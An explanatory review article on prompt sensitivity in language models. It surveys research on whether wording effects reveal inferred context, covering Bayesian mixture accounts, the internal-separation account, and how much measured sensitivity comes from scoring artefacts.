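# Using prompt sensitivity to study what language models infer

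## Prompt engineering, prompt experiments and the argument from sensitivity

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a language model's output after someone alters a request in a way people judge irrelevant to the task, such as by swapping in a synonym or dropping a capital letter. Most researchers treat it as a fault to remove, and many users treat it as a reason to look for a phrase that scores better. A smaller group treats it as evidence of what the model infers. A short request leaves out who is asking, why, and in what setting, yet the answer usually fits some people and settings better than others. If small changes in wording alter that fit, then planned changes might show what a model infers when a request gives little context.

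### From prompt to answer

A language model is a program that takes text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software produces an answer by picking one token using these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again, until the answer is complete. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it answers, including any standing instructions and worked examples.

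The software can pick each token by sampling or by greedy decoding. Sampling draws a token at random, with more likely tokens drawn more often, so one prompt can yield many different answers. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. As Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, this hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. The chosen token looks the same in the output whether its probability was 40% or 99%.

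A model's answers to the same prompt can vary widely, so someone who tries two wordings once each and gets two different answers learns very little about the effect of the wording. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), the prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in the originality of models' answers, and repeated sampling from the same model accounted for 11%. For fluency (the number of ideas), the prompt accounted for 4% and repeated sampling for 34%.

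Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a large body of text. The resulting base model continues documents, so after a question it may produce an answer, or four more questions, as in an exam paper. Most developers then train it further on instructions paired with good responses to produce an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat assistants. Both kinds still output probabilities for the next token, but tuning settles in advance much of what type of document the model will produce, which is open with a base model.

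In an invented example of prompt sensitivity, one person asks an assistant, "My sourdough starter smells of nail varnish remover. What should I do?" Another types "sourdough starter smells like nail varnish remover what do i do". Most people would consider these the same request. But when each prompt is sampled a hundred times, the first mostly yields a page on feeding ratios in grams, and the second mostly yields three reassuring sentences. One explanation is that lower-case letters and missing punctuation raise the probability of text suited to a beginner in a hurry. The hurried beginner is then an inferred context, meaning one that the output implies but the prompt doesn't state. "Infer" here describes how the probabilities change with the text, and doesn't imply that the model is aware of anything.

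In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) treat a model as a mathematical function from a prompt to the log probabilities of the next token. They found that in benchmark tests the template, the fixed wording into which a tester inserts each question, typically influences the raw scores behind those probabilities more than the questions do.

### Two reasons to change a prompt

*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, describes prompt engineering as a loop of running a prompt template over a dataset, scoring the answers and changing the template. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) defines it more critically, as optimising a prompt for one model, task and dataset, often by brute force or with tricks that the engineer neither understands nor tries to understand.

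Ari Holtzman and Chenhao Tan are computer scientists at the University of Chicago, and theirs is a position paper, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in its 2025 track for such papers. They argue that researchers look down on prompting because they confuse prompt engineering with something else, which the two call prompt science: using a model's inputs to "discover and confirm regularities in their output distributions". (Chirag Shah had already used the name for a different purpose. Shah (2024), in *From Prompt Engineering to Prompt Science With Human in the Loop*, is concerned with researchers who use language models to generate or analyse their data, so there the model is the instrument. For Holtzman and Tan it is the specimen.)

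Prompt science, in their sense, has an exploratory part and a confirmatory part. Exploratory prompting means trying new prompts to find behaviour that nobody has described. A prompting study, or prompt experiment, varies prompts in a structured way to confirm a hypothesis. They illustrate the two parts with a pair of papers on GPT-4. The first, from 2023, was exploratory and reported a string of surprising abilities in an early version of the model. The second, from 2024, varied one aspect of the prompt at a time. It found, for instance, that the model could decode text in a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but had trouble encoding text in it.

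Holtzman and Tan also require prompt science to make falsifiable claims. Their example is that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt improves accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

An engineer trying to raise a model's score on a set of word problems may change several parts of the prompt at once, such as the tone, the worked examples, the order of the instructions and a phrase telling the model to think step by step. The engineer records the score, stops when it stops rising, and can conclude only that the best prompt beat the others on these problems with this model. If that prompt contains the step-by-step phrase, the engineer doesn't know whether the phrase helped. An experimenter adds or removes only that phrase, repeats the comparison over many problems and several versions of the surrounding text, and keeps the answers as well as the scores. The experimenter may then conclude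 that the phrase raises accuracy by some amount under those conditions, or that it does not. The second result is still a finding for the experimenter, whereas the engineer would discard the prompt.

The measured benefit of a step-by-step prompt depends on what it is compared with. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared it with two kinds of direct answer. For the first, they asked the model to give only its final answer. For the second, they wrote the start of the model's answer themselves and let it generate at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning. With its built-in reasoning mode off, the commercial model Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 percentage points on competition mathematics from the step-by-step prompt in the first comparison and 16.0 in the second.

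The recorded answers explain the gap. When the prompt asked for the answer alone, Qwen4-Max wrote more than 16 tokens on 79% of the questions, and all 80 of the long answers sampled from across the benchmarks contained a step of reasoning. The model was therefore already reasoning on most questions in the comparison condition. By Ariel and colleagues' count, 16 of 20 published comparisons had left models free to do this. An engineer would have no reason to notice, since the step-by-step prompt does better by either measure, but anyone who wants to know what the phrase does has to take it into account.

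### The argument from brittleness

Critics of prompting often object that it is brittle. Early studies found that changing only a prompt's formatting could substantially change a model's accuracy, and results that depend on a stray space look unscientific. Holtzman and Tan answer several such complaints, including the charge that researchers can pick whichever prompt suits them. Their answer on brittleness is the most ambitious because they use this sensitivity as an argument for prompting.

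1. A prompt gives little context. A typed request rarely includes who wrote it, for what purpose, or how much the writer already knows. This is an empirical observation, and an easy one to accept.
2. Training rewards a model for capturing the unstated author and situation. Text by a chemist continues differently from text by a schoolchild, so a model that picks up the difference predicts better. That the information is useful for prediction is close to a truism. That a particular model has learnt to use it is an empirical claim and needs evidence of its own.
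3. Small cues therefore carry weight when a prompt contains little else. This too is empirical, and it yields a prediction: stating more of the context should shrink the effect of any one cue.
4. Sensitivity therefore reveals which cues matter to a model, and what the model takes them to imply. The first half is empirical, since a sound experiment can establish that a cue changed the output. The second half is interpretation.

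Holtzman and Tan illustrate the idea with a comma, which people may think is meaningless in a prompt. Suppose that in the training text, correct answers to mathematics problems followed a well-placed comma 80% of the time and a misplaced one only 40% of the time (the numbers are hypothetical). A model that gets more problems wrong after a misplaced comma is then doing what its training rewarded, even though this doesn't help the user.

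The argument is weakest between its third and fourth steps. The first three steps give a reason to expect sensitivity, but they don't establish that the sensitivity researchers observe has this origin, and the position paper contains no experiment that would. In the conference version of the paper, Holtzman and Tan warn that "we can easily fool ourselves" by mixing up our understanding of words with the models'. Someone who reads "beginner in a hurry" into a short answer about sourdough may be making this mistake.

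Some evidence does fit the third step. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions and found that a few solved examples in the prompt made the models considerably less sensitive to changes in the template. This matches the prediction that more context reduces sensitivity. However, solved examples also show the expected form of the answer, which could explain the result on its own.

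Holtzman and Tan add a supporting observation, that instruction tuning has reduced sensitivity at a measurable cost in flexibility. Later results on the first half of that are mixed:

- Qin and colleagues found tuned models less sensitive than base models.
- *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that conventionally tuned models are often more sensitive than the base models they came from. For Llama-3-8B this held with every training dataset.
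- *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) examines the narrower case of training on a single task. Sensitivity fell sharply in Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. At 8 billion, one training instruction lowered it by 31% and another raised it by 50%.

Whether tuning reduces sensitivity probably matters little to the argument from sensitivity. If it does, that could be because tuning fixes the context in advance (a helpful assistant, an ordinary user) and leaves the model less to infer, but it could equally be because tuning repairs a fault.

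### Three rival readings

The most common view is that prompt sensitivity is only a fault. Qin and colleagues treat it as instability under changes that carry no meaning. In their example, a model is asked which animal does not lay eggs, and changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switches its answer from the correct option, dogs, to a wrong one. They also break a model's score for an answer into contributions from combinations of words in the question. When a template change altered the answer, about half of the important contributions reversed sign, and most were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. These contributions would also change if the model were making inferences from cues in the prompt, so the finding does not distinguish between the two views. The wrong answer is harder for Holtzman and Tan to explain, because the correct answer does not depend on who is asking.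 They could reply, as with the comma, that capitals might be associated with careless documents full of mistakes. But any error could be explained this way, so the explanation is useful only if it can be used to predict in advance which cues will lower accuracy.

A second explanation is that the sensitivity comes from the test. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) covers seven models, six benchmarks and twelve prompt templates, and attributes much of the reported sensitivity to rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong when the model phrases it in an unexpected way. When a language model scored the answers instead, the variation between templates fell substantially. Where scoring accounts for the variation, there is less model behaviour to interpret.

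On the third reading, the changes in output are real but follow no pattern. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) studied models that grade other models' answers. They gave each judge five wordings of the same grading instructions, which human raters had confirmed to be highly equivalent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the judges' agreement with themselves fell from 0.89 with a fixed wording to 0.24 across wordings. The researchers then coded the prompts for six features, such as the role given to the judge and the formality of the language, and found that none consistently improved agreement.

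If wording effects are noise, the remedy is to average over many wordings. Messing's statistical model does this by treating each wording as a random draw from a population of equivalent ones. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, a difference small enough to average away. But the method requires that all the wordings measure the same thing, and on the inference reading they may not. If careless typing marks the writer as a beginner, the two sourdough prompts call for different answers, and averaging the results would not describe how the model responds to either prompt.

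The lottery result is also weaker support for noise than it seems. Subasic and colleagues tested whether any feature of the wording raised agreement between models, but not whether it pushed grades up or down, so they could have missed a consistent effect on grades. Their appendix suggests that asking whether a reply is "clear and easy to comprehend", where another prompt asks whether it is "understandable", hints that ease is in question and may raise the standard. They conclude that models are sensitive to such hints, which is close to Holtzman and Tan's position.

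All three rival explanations could account for some of the variation. Inference would differ from them in that a cue should move answers in the direction its meaning suggests, and do so again on new questions. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) designed their measures in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* to test for such directional shifts. They varied only the prompt, holding the model, input, decoding and output format fixed, and checked whether a prompt that stressed contradiction between two sentences made the label "contradiction" more frequent. Across their three tasks, prompts measurably shifted judgments and the choice of evidence. But these prompts openly stressed what the model should look for, so the shifts are closer to instruction following than to inference from an unintended cue.

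## How a model can infer unstated context from wording

The argument from sensitivity depends on a mechanism by which a small cue can change the answer. The usual proposal is that a prompt's wording makes some authors and kinds of document more probable than others. A short equation expresses this idea and gives the expected size of a cue's effect.

### The mixture formula

p(answer | prompt) = Σ<sub>z</sub> p(answer | prompt, z) × p(z | prompt)

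- **p(answer | prompt)** is the probability of an answer after a given prompt. The vertical bar means "given".
- **z** is one possible context: who is writing, for what purpose, in what kind of document. It can include the task itself, since prompts influence which task the model infers, as *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* argues.
- **p(z | prompt)** is the probability of that context once the prompt is known.
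- **p(answer | prompt, z)** is the probability the answer would have if the context were certain.
- **Σ<sub>z</sub>** means adding up the results for every possible context.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities from evidence, p(z | prompt) is proportional to p(z) × p(prompt | z). Here p(z) is how common the context is overall, and p(prompt | z) is how probable the prompt is in that context. So a sourdough question in lower case points to a hurried beginner only to the extent that hurried beginners type this way more often than other people.

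The formula follows from probability theory and holds for any set of contexts, so by itself it predicts nothing about language models. It becomes a hypothesis about them when someone specifies the contexts and proposes that wording changes a model's answers mainly by changing the probabilities of those contexts.

Suppose two contexts are equally likely beforehand. In the first, perhaps a carefully edited textbook, the model answers correctly with probability 0.8. In the second, a careless forum post, the probability is 0.4. Wording A is four times as probable in the first context as in the second, and wording B is four times as probable in the second as in the first. After wording A, the first context has probability 0.8, so the probability of a correct answer is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. After wording B, the first context has probability 0.2, so the probability of a correct answer is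 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48.

Both prompts could also include a sentence that favours the first context 99 to 1. If that sentence and the wording are independent evidence, their odds multiply.

| Prompt | Odds of first context to second | Probability of first context | Probability of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 4 to 1 | 0.800 | 0.720 |
| Wording B | 1 to 4 | 0.200 | 0.480 |
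| Wording A plus sentence | 396 to 1 | 0.997 | 0.799 |
| Wording B plus sentence | 24.75 to 1 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The gap between the wordings falls from 24 percentage points to about 1.5. The wording is as strong evidence as before, since switching from B to A still multiplies the odds by 16, but it changes the probability less because little uncertainty remains.

Adding information to a prompt doesn't always shrink the gap, however. If a prompt favours the first context 99 to 1, and a new sentence favours the second by the same amount, the odds return to even and the gap grows from 1.5 points back to 24. A prompt with conflicting cues should therefore be more sensitive to wording than a shorter one with a single clear cue. If the answer is equally probable in both contexts, wording should have no effect, however strongly it favours one context.

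*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) states a related condition formally. If every wording a user might choose leads to the same inference about the task, the system behaves as if it had observed the task directly. If the wording identifies the task only partly, the system has to average over the tasks that remain possible.

The formula also predicts the direction of an effect. In the example, anything that favours the first context should raise accuracy, whether a comma, a greeting or a plain statement of where the text comes from. The size of the effect should depend on associations in the training text, including ones that people would think irrelevant. Holtzman and Tan explain "let's think step by step" this way, arguing that people use such phrases before they write out their reasoning and that written-out reasoning tends to go with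 correct answers. This prediction is harder to check than the other two, because few outsiders can examine a commercial model's training text.

### Hidden concepts and simulated authors

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) uses the formula to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", without being told that the task is to give nationalities. In this account, each training document follows a hidden concept, such as the way short biographies run from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer which concept applies, and the examples in a prompt are evidence of which one does.

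Prompts don't look like training documents. After "German", a biography would go on to the person's occupation, but the prompt jumps to Mahatma Gandhi. Each join between examples is therefore improbable text that could mislead the model. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's prediction still becomes the best possible one as examples accumulate, provided each example gives more information about the concept than the joins obscure. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that a simple artificial process generated the training documents.

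They then trained small models on about 1,000 synthetic documents generated from five concepts. The models learned in context, but this failed when the training data contained only one concept, when it contained every possible transition between tokens but at random, and when the prompts followed concepts absent from training. In-context learning thus depended on a mixture of concepts in the training text, as the formula requires.

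Two of their other results fit less well. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, although the proof treats the evidence as roughly a product over examples, which is the same in any order. Accuracy also depended on architecture. In one setting, an LSTM (an older kind of network) reached 96% and a 16-layer transformer (the kind used in current language models) reached 85%, though the two predicted unseen text about equally well. Knowing the training distribution was therefore not enough to predict how a model would respond to a prompt.

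The concepts in that work are abstract patterns. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) proposed that the context a model infers also includes an author. It claims that models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and that these representations then influence what the model writes. These two claims correspond to the two terms inside the sum.

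Andreas illustrated both with an imaginary encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, one third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article has one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles and sampled new ones from it. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with the third type. Most individual articles therefore gave a coherent account of the imaginary world, although the network as a whole did not. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

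For a full-sized model, Andreas drew on experiments with TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the model's answers were truthful. A prompt that attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith", who had deliberated carefully and wished to be truthful, raised this to 58%, and a prompt filled with conspiracy theories and pseudoscience lowered it to under 20%. Neither of these two prompts contained information about the test questions. The drop is better evidence of inference than the rise, because the Professor Smith prompt stated the desired behaviour. Andreas cautions that the experiments show only limited aspects of belief and intention that are useful for particular tasks, and that 42% of the answers were wrong even with the Professor Smith prompt.

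### Tests on trained models

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested some of the formula's numerical predictions on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They filled the prompt with up to 128 yes-or-no questions, each answered as a certain persona would, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. They then measured the probability that the model's next answer would match the persona. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activations while it runs.

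Their model has only two contexts, the persona and everything else. Working with the logarithm of the odds turns multiplication into addition:

log odds of persona = b + γN<sup>1−α</sup> + am

Here b is the odds before any examples, N is the number of examples, and m is the strength of the steering. The constants γ and a weight the examples and the steering, respectively, and α makes each example add less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues interpret examples as evidence and steering as a change in how probable the persona was to begin with.

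When log odds rise steadily, probability rises slowly at first, steeply around even odds, and then levels off. The model's answers followed this kind of S-shaped curve. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predicted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed ones, averaged over five personas. The formula also predicted how many examples would make the persona the more probable context, with a correlation of 0.97.

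In the S-curve, as in the worked example, a cue has the most effect when the contexts are nearly balanced. But the fit is limited evidence for Bayesian inference, because the researchers adjusted four constants to match average behaviour and other processes also produce S-shaped curves. Dozens of answers in one persona's voice also indicate the context much more clearly than a stray comma does.

Coin flips allow a stricter comparison because anyone can calculate the ideal answer. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that all the models they tested started with a bias towards heads. Base models still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80% when told that the coin landed on heads at some other rate. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better. Showing the models as few as three flips improved their predictions considerably, though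 even 100 flips didn't make them fully accurate. When the simulated coin switched from 75% heads to 25% halfway through a sequence, the predictions resembled Bayesian updating in which older flips gradually lose weight.

A sentence that would make the context clear to a human reader may be weak evidence for a model, while a few examples carrying the same information may be strong evidence. So if stating the context in a prompt fails to reduce sensitivity, the inference account could be wrong, or the model could have given the statement little weight. Measuring how much the statement alone changes the model's answers would help separate these possibilities.

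### Behaving as if inferring

Gupta and colleagues ask whether the models' predictions behave as Bayesian predictions would, and say they are not claiming that the models are Bayesian. The two can differ because a system trained to predict text from mixed sources will tend to match the mixture formula to the extent that it predicts well, even if it does not list contexts, assign them probabilities or multiply anything. Bigelow and colleagues likewise leave open which algorithm produces the behaviour they measured.

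A model's behaviour can show that it departs from Bayesian inference. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested for the martingale property, which Bayesian predictors must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information, as with repeated flips of one coin. If a Bayesian predictor generates more flips from its own predictions and updates on them, its prediction may move up or down but should stay the same on average, because made-up data contain no new information. The researchers found violations of this property, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

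More recent models can do the arithmetic when they can reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to state probabilities and revise them as evidence arrived, for example to classify fictional proteins from simulated measurements. Without reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. With reasoning, they computed exact answers and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence, and when they could also run code, they closely approximated answers that have no exact formula. These results give little evidence about the effect of a comma, because a model that applies Bayes' rule to a list of hypotheses in its written reasoning is solving a stated problem, while the argument from sensitivity concerns contexts that nobody has listed.

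The argument from sensitivity can still hold despite Falck and colleagues' result, because it requires only that cues move answers towards those that suit the context they indicate, not that the weights be exactly right. But inferring contexts from answers requires caution, since different hidden quantities can produce the same behaviour. The figures of 0.72 and 0.48 in the worked example would also result if accuracy were 0.9 in the first context and 0.3 in the second, and each wording favoured its context by only 7 to 3. An experimenter who saw only those two results couldn't tell a strong cue between moderately different contexts from a weaker cue between very different ones. Adding the 99-to-1 sentence would distinguish the two cases, because accuracy would be near 80% in the first and near 90% in the second.

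A model may also infer a context without using it, in which case Andreas's first claim holds but the second fails. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports such a case. Its prompts implied that the writer wanted either recognition or an honest evaluation, and they varied separately in warmth. A classifier trained on the models' internal states for the warm prompts identified the intent behind the neutral ones with scores of 0.63 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect, so it was detecting more than tone. But the evidence that the inferred intent affected the models' behaviour was weaker and varied between models.

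*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) found a similar gap in a task where models followed instructions from two speakers but could safely infer omitted details from only one of them. For two of the three models, confidence scores differed between the speakers on exactly the instructions that called for inference. But the models did not consistently act on this difference. They either guessed with high confidence, even where asking had little downside, or asked the reliable speaker needless questions. Researchers who look only at final answers in a prompt experiment would miss such inferences, so a lack of effect doesn't show that the model failed to register the cue.

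### The human precedent

People also draw conclusions from wording that go beyond its literal meaning. In the classic account, the philosopher Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, for example by saying enough and being relevant, and work out what the speaker must mean for that assumption to hold. Someone who hears "some of the guests have left" usually concludes that others are still there, though the sentence would also be true if everyone had gone.

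The psychologist Norbert Schwarz applied this to surveys in *Self-Reports* (1999). In one example, respondents rated their success in life on an eleven-point scale. Fewer chose the lower half when the scale ran from −5 to 5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, apparently because they took −5 to mean outright failure and 0 on the 0-to-10 scale to mean only a lack of success. The two scales were formally equivalent, but respondents used the numbers to work out what the question meant.

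In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie made the argument closest to Holtzman and Tan's. Psychologists had often treated it as irrational to respond differently to two logically equivalent descriptions. Sher and McKenzie replied that doing so can be sensible, because a speaker's choice between the descriptions can itself convey information. People are more inclined to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, so a listener who hears the phrase has some evidence that the glass was once full.

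The parallel is a reason not to assume that every response to an "irrelevant" change is an error, but it doesn't show that models respond to the same cues as people. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested this directly in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* They made dozens of variants of a basic instruction for labelling texts, with synonyms, typing errors, reordered labels, different label sets, added definitions and requests such as "be careful with your answer". Five open models labelled texts for offensiveness, politeness, irony and emotion, giving 100 answers per text and variant. Human annotators labelled texts for offensiveness and emotion using ten of the same prompts, with ten people for each combination of text and prompt. No annotator saw more than one variant of the same task.

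The researchers measured how far each variant moved the distribution of answers away from the one for the basic instruction, with 0 meaning no difference. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but most of the human figure is probably sampling noise, so it doesn't show that people are more sensitive to wording. Samples of ten differ from one another by chance far more than samples of a hundred. Changing only a conjunction in the instruction gave a human figure of 0.31 or 0.32, even though a statistical test found no effect of that change. The variation in scores between variants is more informative, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models.

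Replacing the labels with alternatives had large effects on models and statistically detectable effects on people. This agreement is weak, because new labels partly change the task. Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and reversed label order affect people less than models, but in their own tests each of these changes significantly affected people in one of the two tasks. Asking annotators to be careful significantly affected people's emotion labels but barely affected the models'. This is some evidence against models drawing human-like inferences, because the request has an obvious conversational meaning. However, the effect on people only just passed the usual threshold of significance, and about one of the 18 such comparisons would be expected to do so by chance.

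### The rival account: internal separation

Liu and Chu explain prompt sensitivity through the model's internal processing, without reference to authors or situations. As a prompt passes through a model, each layer transforms a list of numbers called the hidden state, and the final hidden state determines the probabilities for the next token. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the network. In language models, two wordings of the same request started almost together and moved apart. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between them grew from near 0 to about 70.

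They use this distance to set an approximate upper limit on the difference in log probability between two wordings. The limit is the distance between the wordings' hidden states multiplied by the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes with the state. Because the distance grows, the limit stays too high to guarantee that the outputs agree. On this view, a model learns each wording more or less separately in training, and nothing ensures that it learns them equally well.

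Liu and Chu also ran one prompt partway through the model, overwrote its hidden state with that of a paraphrase, and then ran the remaining layers. In Qwen1.5-4B the average difference in the log probability of the correct answer was 2.49 without the intervention. It fell to 1.66 when they intervened a quarter of the way through, 1.06 at halfway and 0.73 at three quarters. The same pattern appeared in all 11 models, the largest of which had 4 billion parameters.

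The comparison with the image classifier is weaker evidence than it appears. Liu and Chu scaled each of the classifier's states to length one, so the distance between two states cannot exceed 2. The language-model distance of 70 must therefore come from unscaled states, and it could partly reflect larger numbers in later layers. Two paraphrases can also move farther apart and still be closer to each other than to any other request. Liu and Chu themselves cite work that found that language models group inputs from the same task.

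The overwriting experiment shows that wording affects the answer through the hidden state. The inference account also requires this, because if lower-case letters make it more probable that the writer is a hurried beginner, the model has to store that difference somewhere before it can affect the answer. The two accounts disagree about what determines the separation, and several observations could distinguish them.

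One test is whether different cues with the same implication have the same effect. Lower-case typing, missing punctuation and the statement "I'm new to this and in a hurry" share few tokens. If all three make the sourdough answer shorter and simpler, inference explains the result more easily than internal separation does. If internal separation is the cause, the effect should depend on how much a change disrupts the text. Liu and Chu's own comparison gives some support for this. Typing errors usually separated the hidden states most, followed by changes of spacing, case and punctuation, and then paraphrases. They attribute this to typing errors breaking words into unfamiliar tokens. But typing errors are also evidence about the writer, so a fair test would compare errors that break up tokens equally but imply different things.

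Adding context to the prompt provides another test. If the inference account is right, a sentence that makes clear who is asking should reduce the effect of the other cues, an unrelated sentence of the same length should not, and a sentence that contradicts the existing cues may increase it. The separation account gives no reason to expect this pattern. Evidence that clearer instructions reduce sensitivity is relevant only if the instructions clarify the context as well as the format of the answer.

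The most direct test would control the training text, as Xie and colleagues did with their synthetic documents. An experimenter could train two small models on identical text, except that misplaced commas would accompany wrong answers in one version and right answers in the other. If the effect of a misplaced comma reversed between the models, the association in the training text would have to be the cause. If both models did worse after a misplaced comma, the separation account or another explanation based on disruption would be more likely.

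## How much sensitivity remains after better scoring and clearer instructions

The inference account and the separation account both explain why a model's answer changes when the wording does, but some reported sensitivity can be explained without either. In some tests, the model gave the same answer but the software scored it differently. In others, the prompt didn't make clear what kind of answer to give. Better scoring and clearer instructions remove much, but not all, of the most dramatic sensitivity.

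### Formatting and the early evidence

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early measurements in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changing only the layout of prompts. They treated a template as a set of labelled fields, such as "Passage:" and "Answer:", and wrote rules for varying the capitals, spaces, separators and numbering while keeping the words. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten formats at random and calculated the spread between the highest and lowest accuracy. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. With LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from 2023, the spread reached 76 points.

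One task asked which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contained. Accuracy was 4% when the prompt used the field names "passage:" and "answer:", and 83% when the two colons were removed. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time, so the colons moved the model towards wrong labels.

A spread is a range, so it grows as researchers try more formats. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from ten formats to twenty would add at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks, so spreads from studies that tried different numbers of formats aren't comparable. With 320 formats, the commercial model GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

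These effects had little visible pattern. When the researchers changed one feature of a format and then another, accuracy kept moving in the same direction about a third of the time, as chance would predict. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, although the separator and numbering style had some predictive value on their own. These results count against the view that each formatting cue has a fixed meaning for models. The inference account doesn't require fixed meanings, since a cue's effect can depend on the rest of the prompt and on a particular model's training data, but it can't predict anything unless the effects have some regularity.

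### How scoring adds to sensitivity

A scoring artefact is an apparent change in behaviour caused by how software reads or marks the answers. Sclar and colleagues used two common scoring methods. Exact prefix matching checks whether the model's text begins with the expected answer. Probability ranking selects the most probable of the allowed answers, without having the model write anything. Single formatting changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 24% of cases under prefix matching and 11% under probability ranking.

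*Flaw or Artifact?*, a 2025 study, compared rigid scoring methods with a more flexible one, in which the model wrote its answer freely and a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether it matched the correct answer. Under probability ranking, the open model Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The standard deviation of its scores was 28 percentage points under probability ranking and 0.5 points when Gemini judged the answers.

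Model rankings also became more consistent across templates. The study ranked the models under each template and calculated how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The table gives the average agreement for the same four open models under both scoring methods. For the last column, human annotators marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark.

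| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, probability ranking | Ranking agreement, model as judge | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |

The rankings still agreed only moderately on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The study also reports a figure of 0.90 for GPQA, but that figure includes three commercial models, and models are easier to rank consistently when some are much stronger than others.

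The improvement doesn't depend on which model acts as judge. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, average accuracy on ARC-Challenge changed by less than 0.2 points for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose standard deviation was 0.020 when it judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini did. The scorer doesn't have to be a language model either. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the usual software, which already recognises equivalent expressions, gave rankings as stable as the judge's.

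For the multiple-choice benchmarks, however, the comparison changed how the model answered as well as how its answers were scored. Probability ranking measures the model's preference immediately after the prompt, whereas a model that writes freely may reason before it settles on an answer. Better answers could therefore account for some of the drop from 0.28 to 0.005.

### Stable averages and changing answers

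The GPQA figure of 52% means that on nearly half of the sampled questions, some templates led Gemma-2 to a correct answer and others to a wrong one. *Flaw or Artifact?* treats its agreement figures as evidence that templates hardly matter. That is largely right for measuring a model's average score, but 52% is low agreement to anyone studying how wording affects answers.

The two findings are compatible because changes on single questions can cancel out, leaving the overall score almost constant. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model's result is the same under every template on 860 of them, which matches the 86% for ARC-Challenge. If the model answers each of the other 140 correctly under a random half of the templates, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation across templates of √(140 × 0.25), or about 6 questions. That is 0.006 in accuracy, close to the 0.005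 observed for Gemma-2.

The study used greedy decoding, so sampling noise doesn't explain these changes. But greedy decoding exaggerates small differences. If a model gives two answers almost equal probability, any change to the prompt can switch which one it outputs, even if the model infers nothing from the change. Such near-ties are probably common on questions as hard as GPQA's, so the changes in output don't yet show that the model inferred anything from the template.

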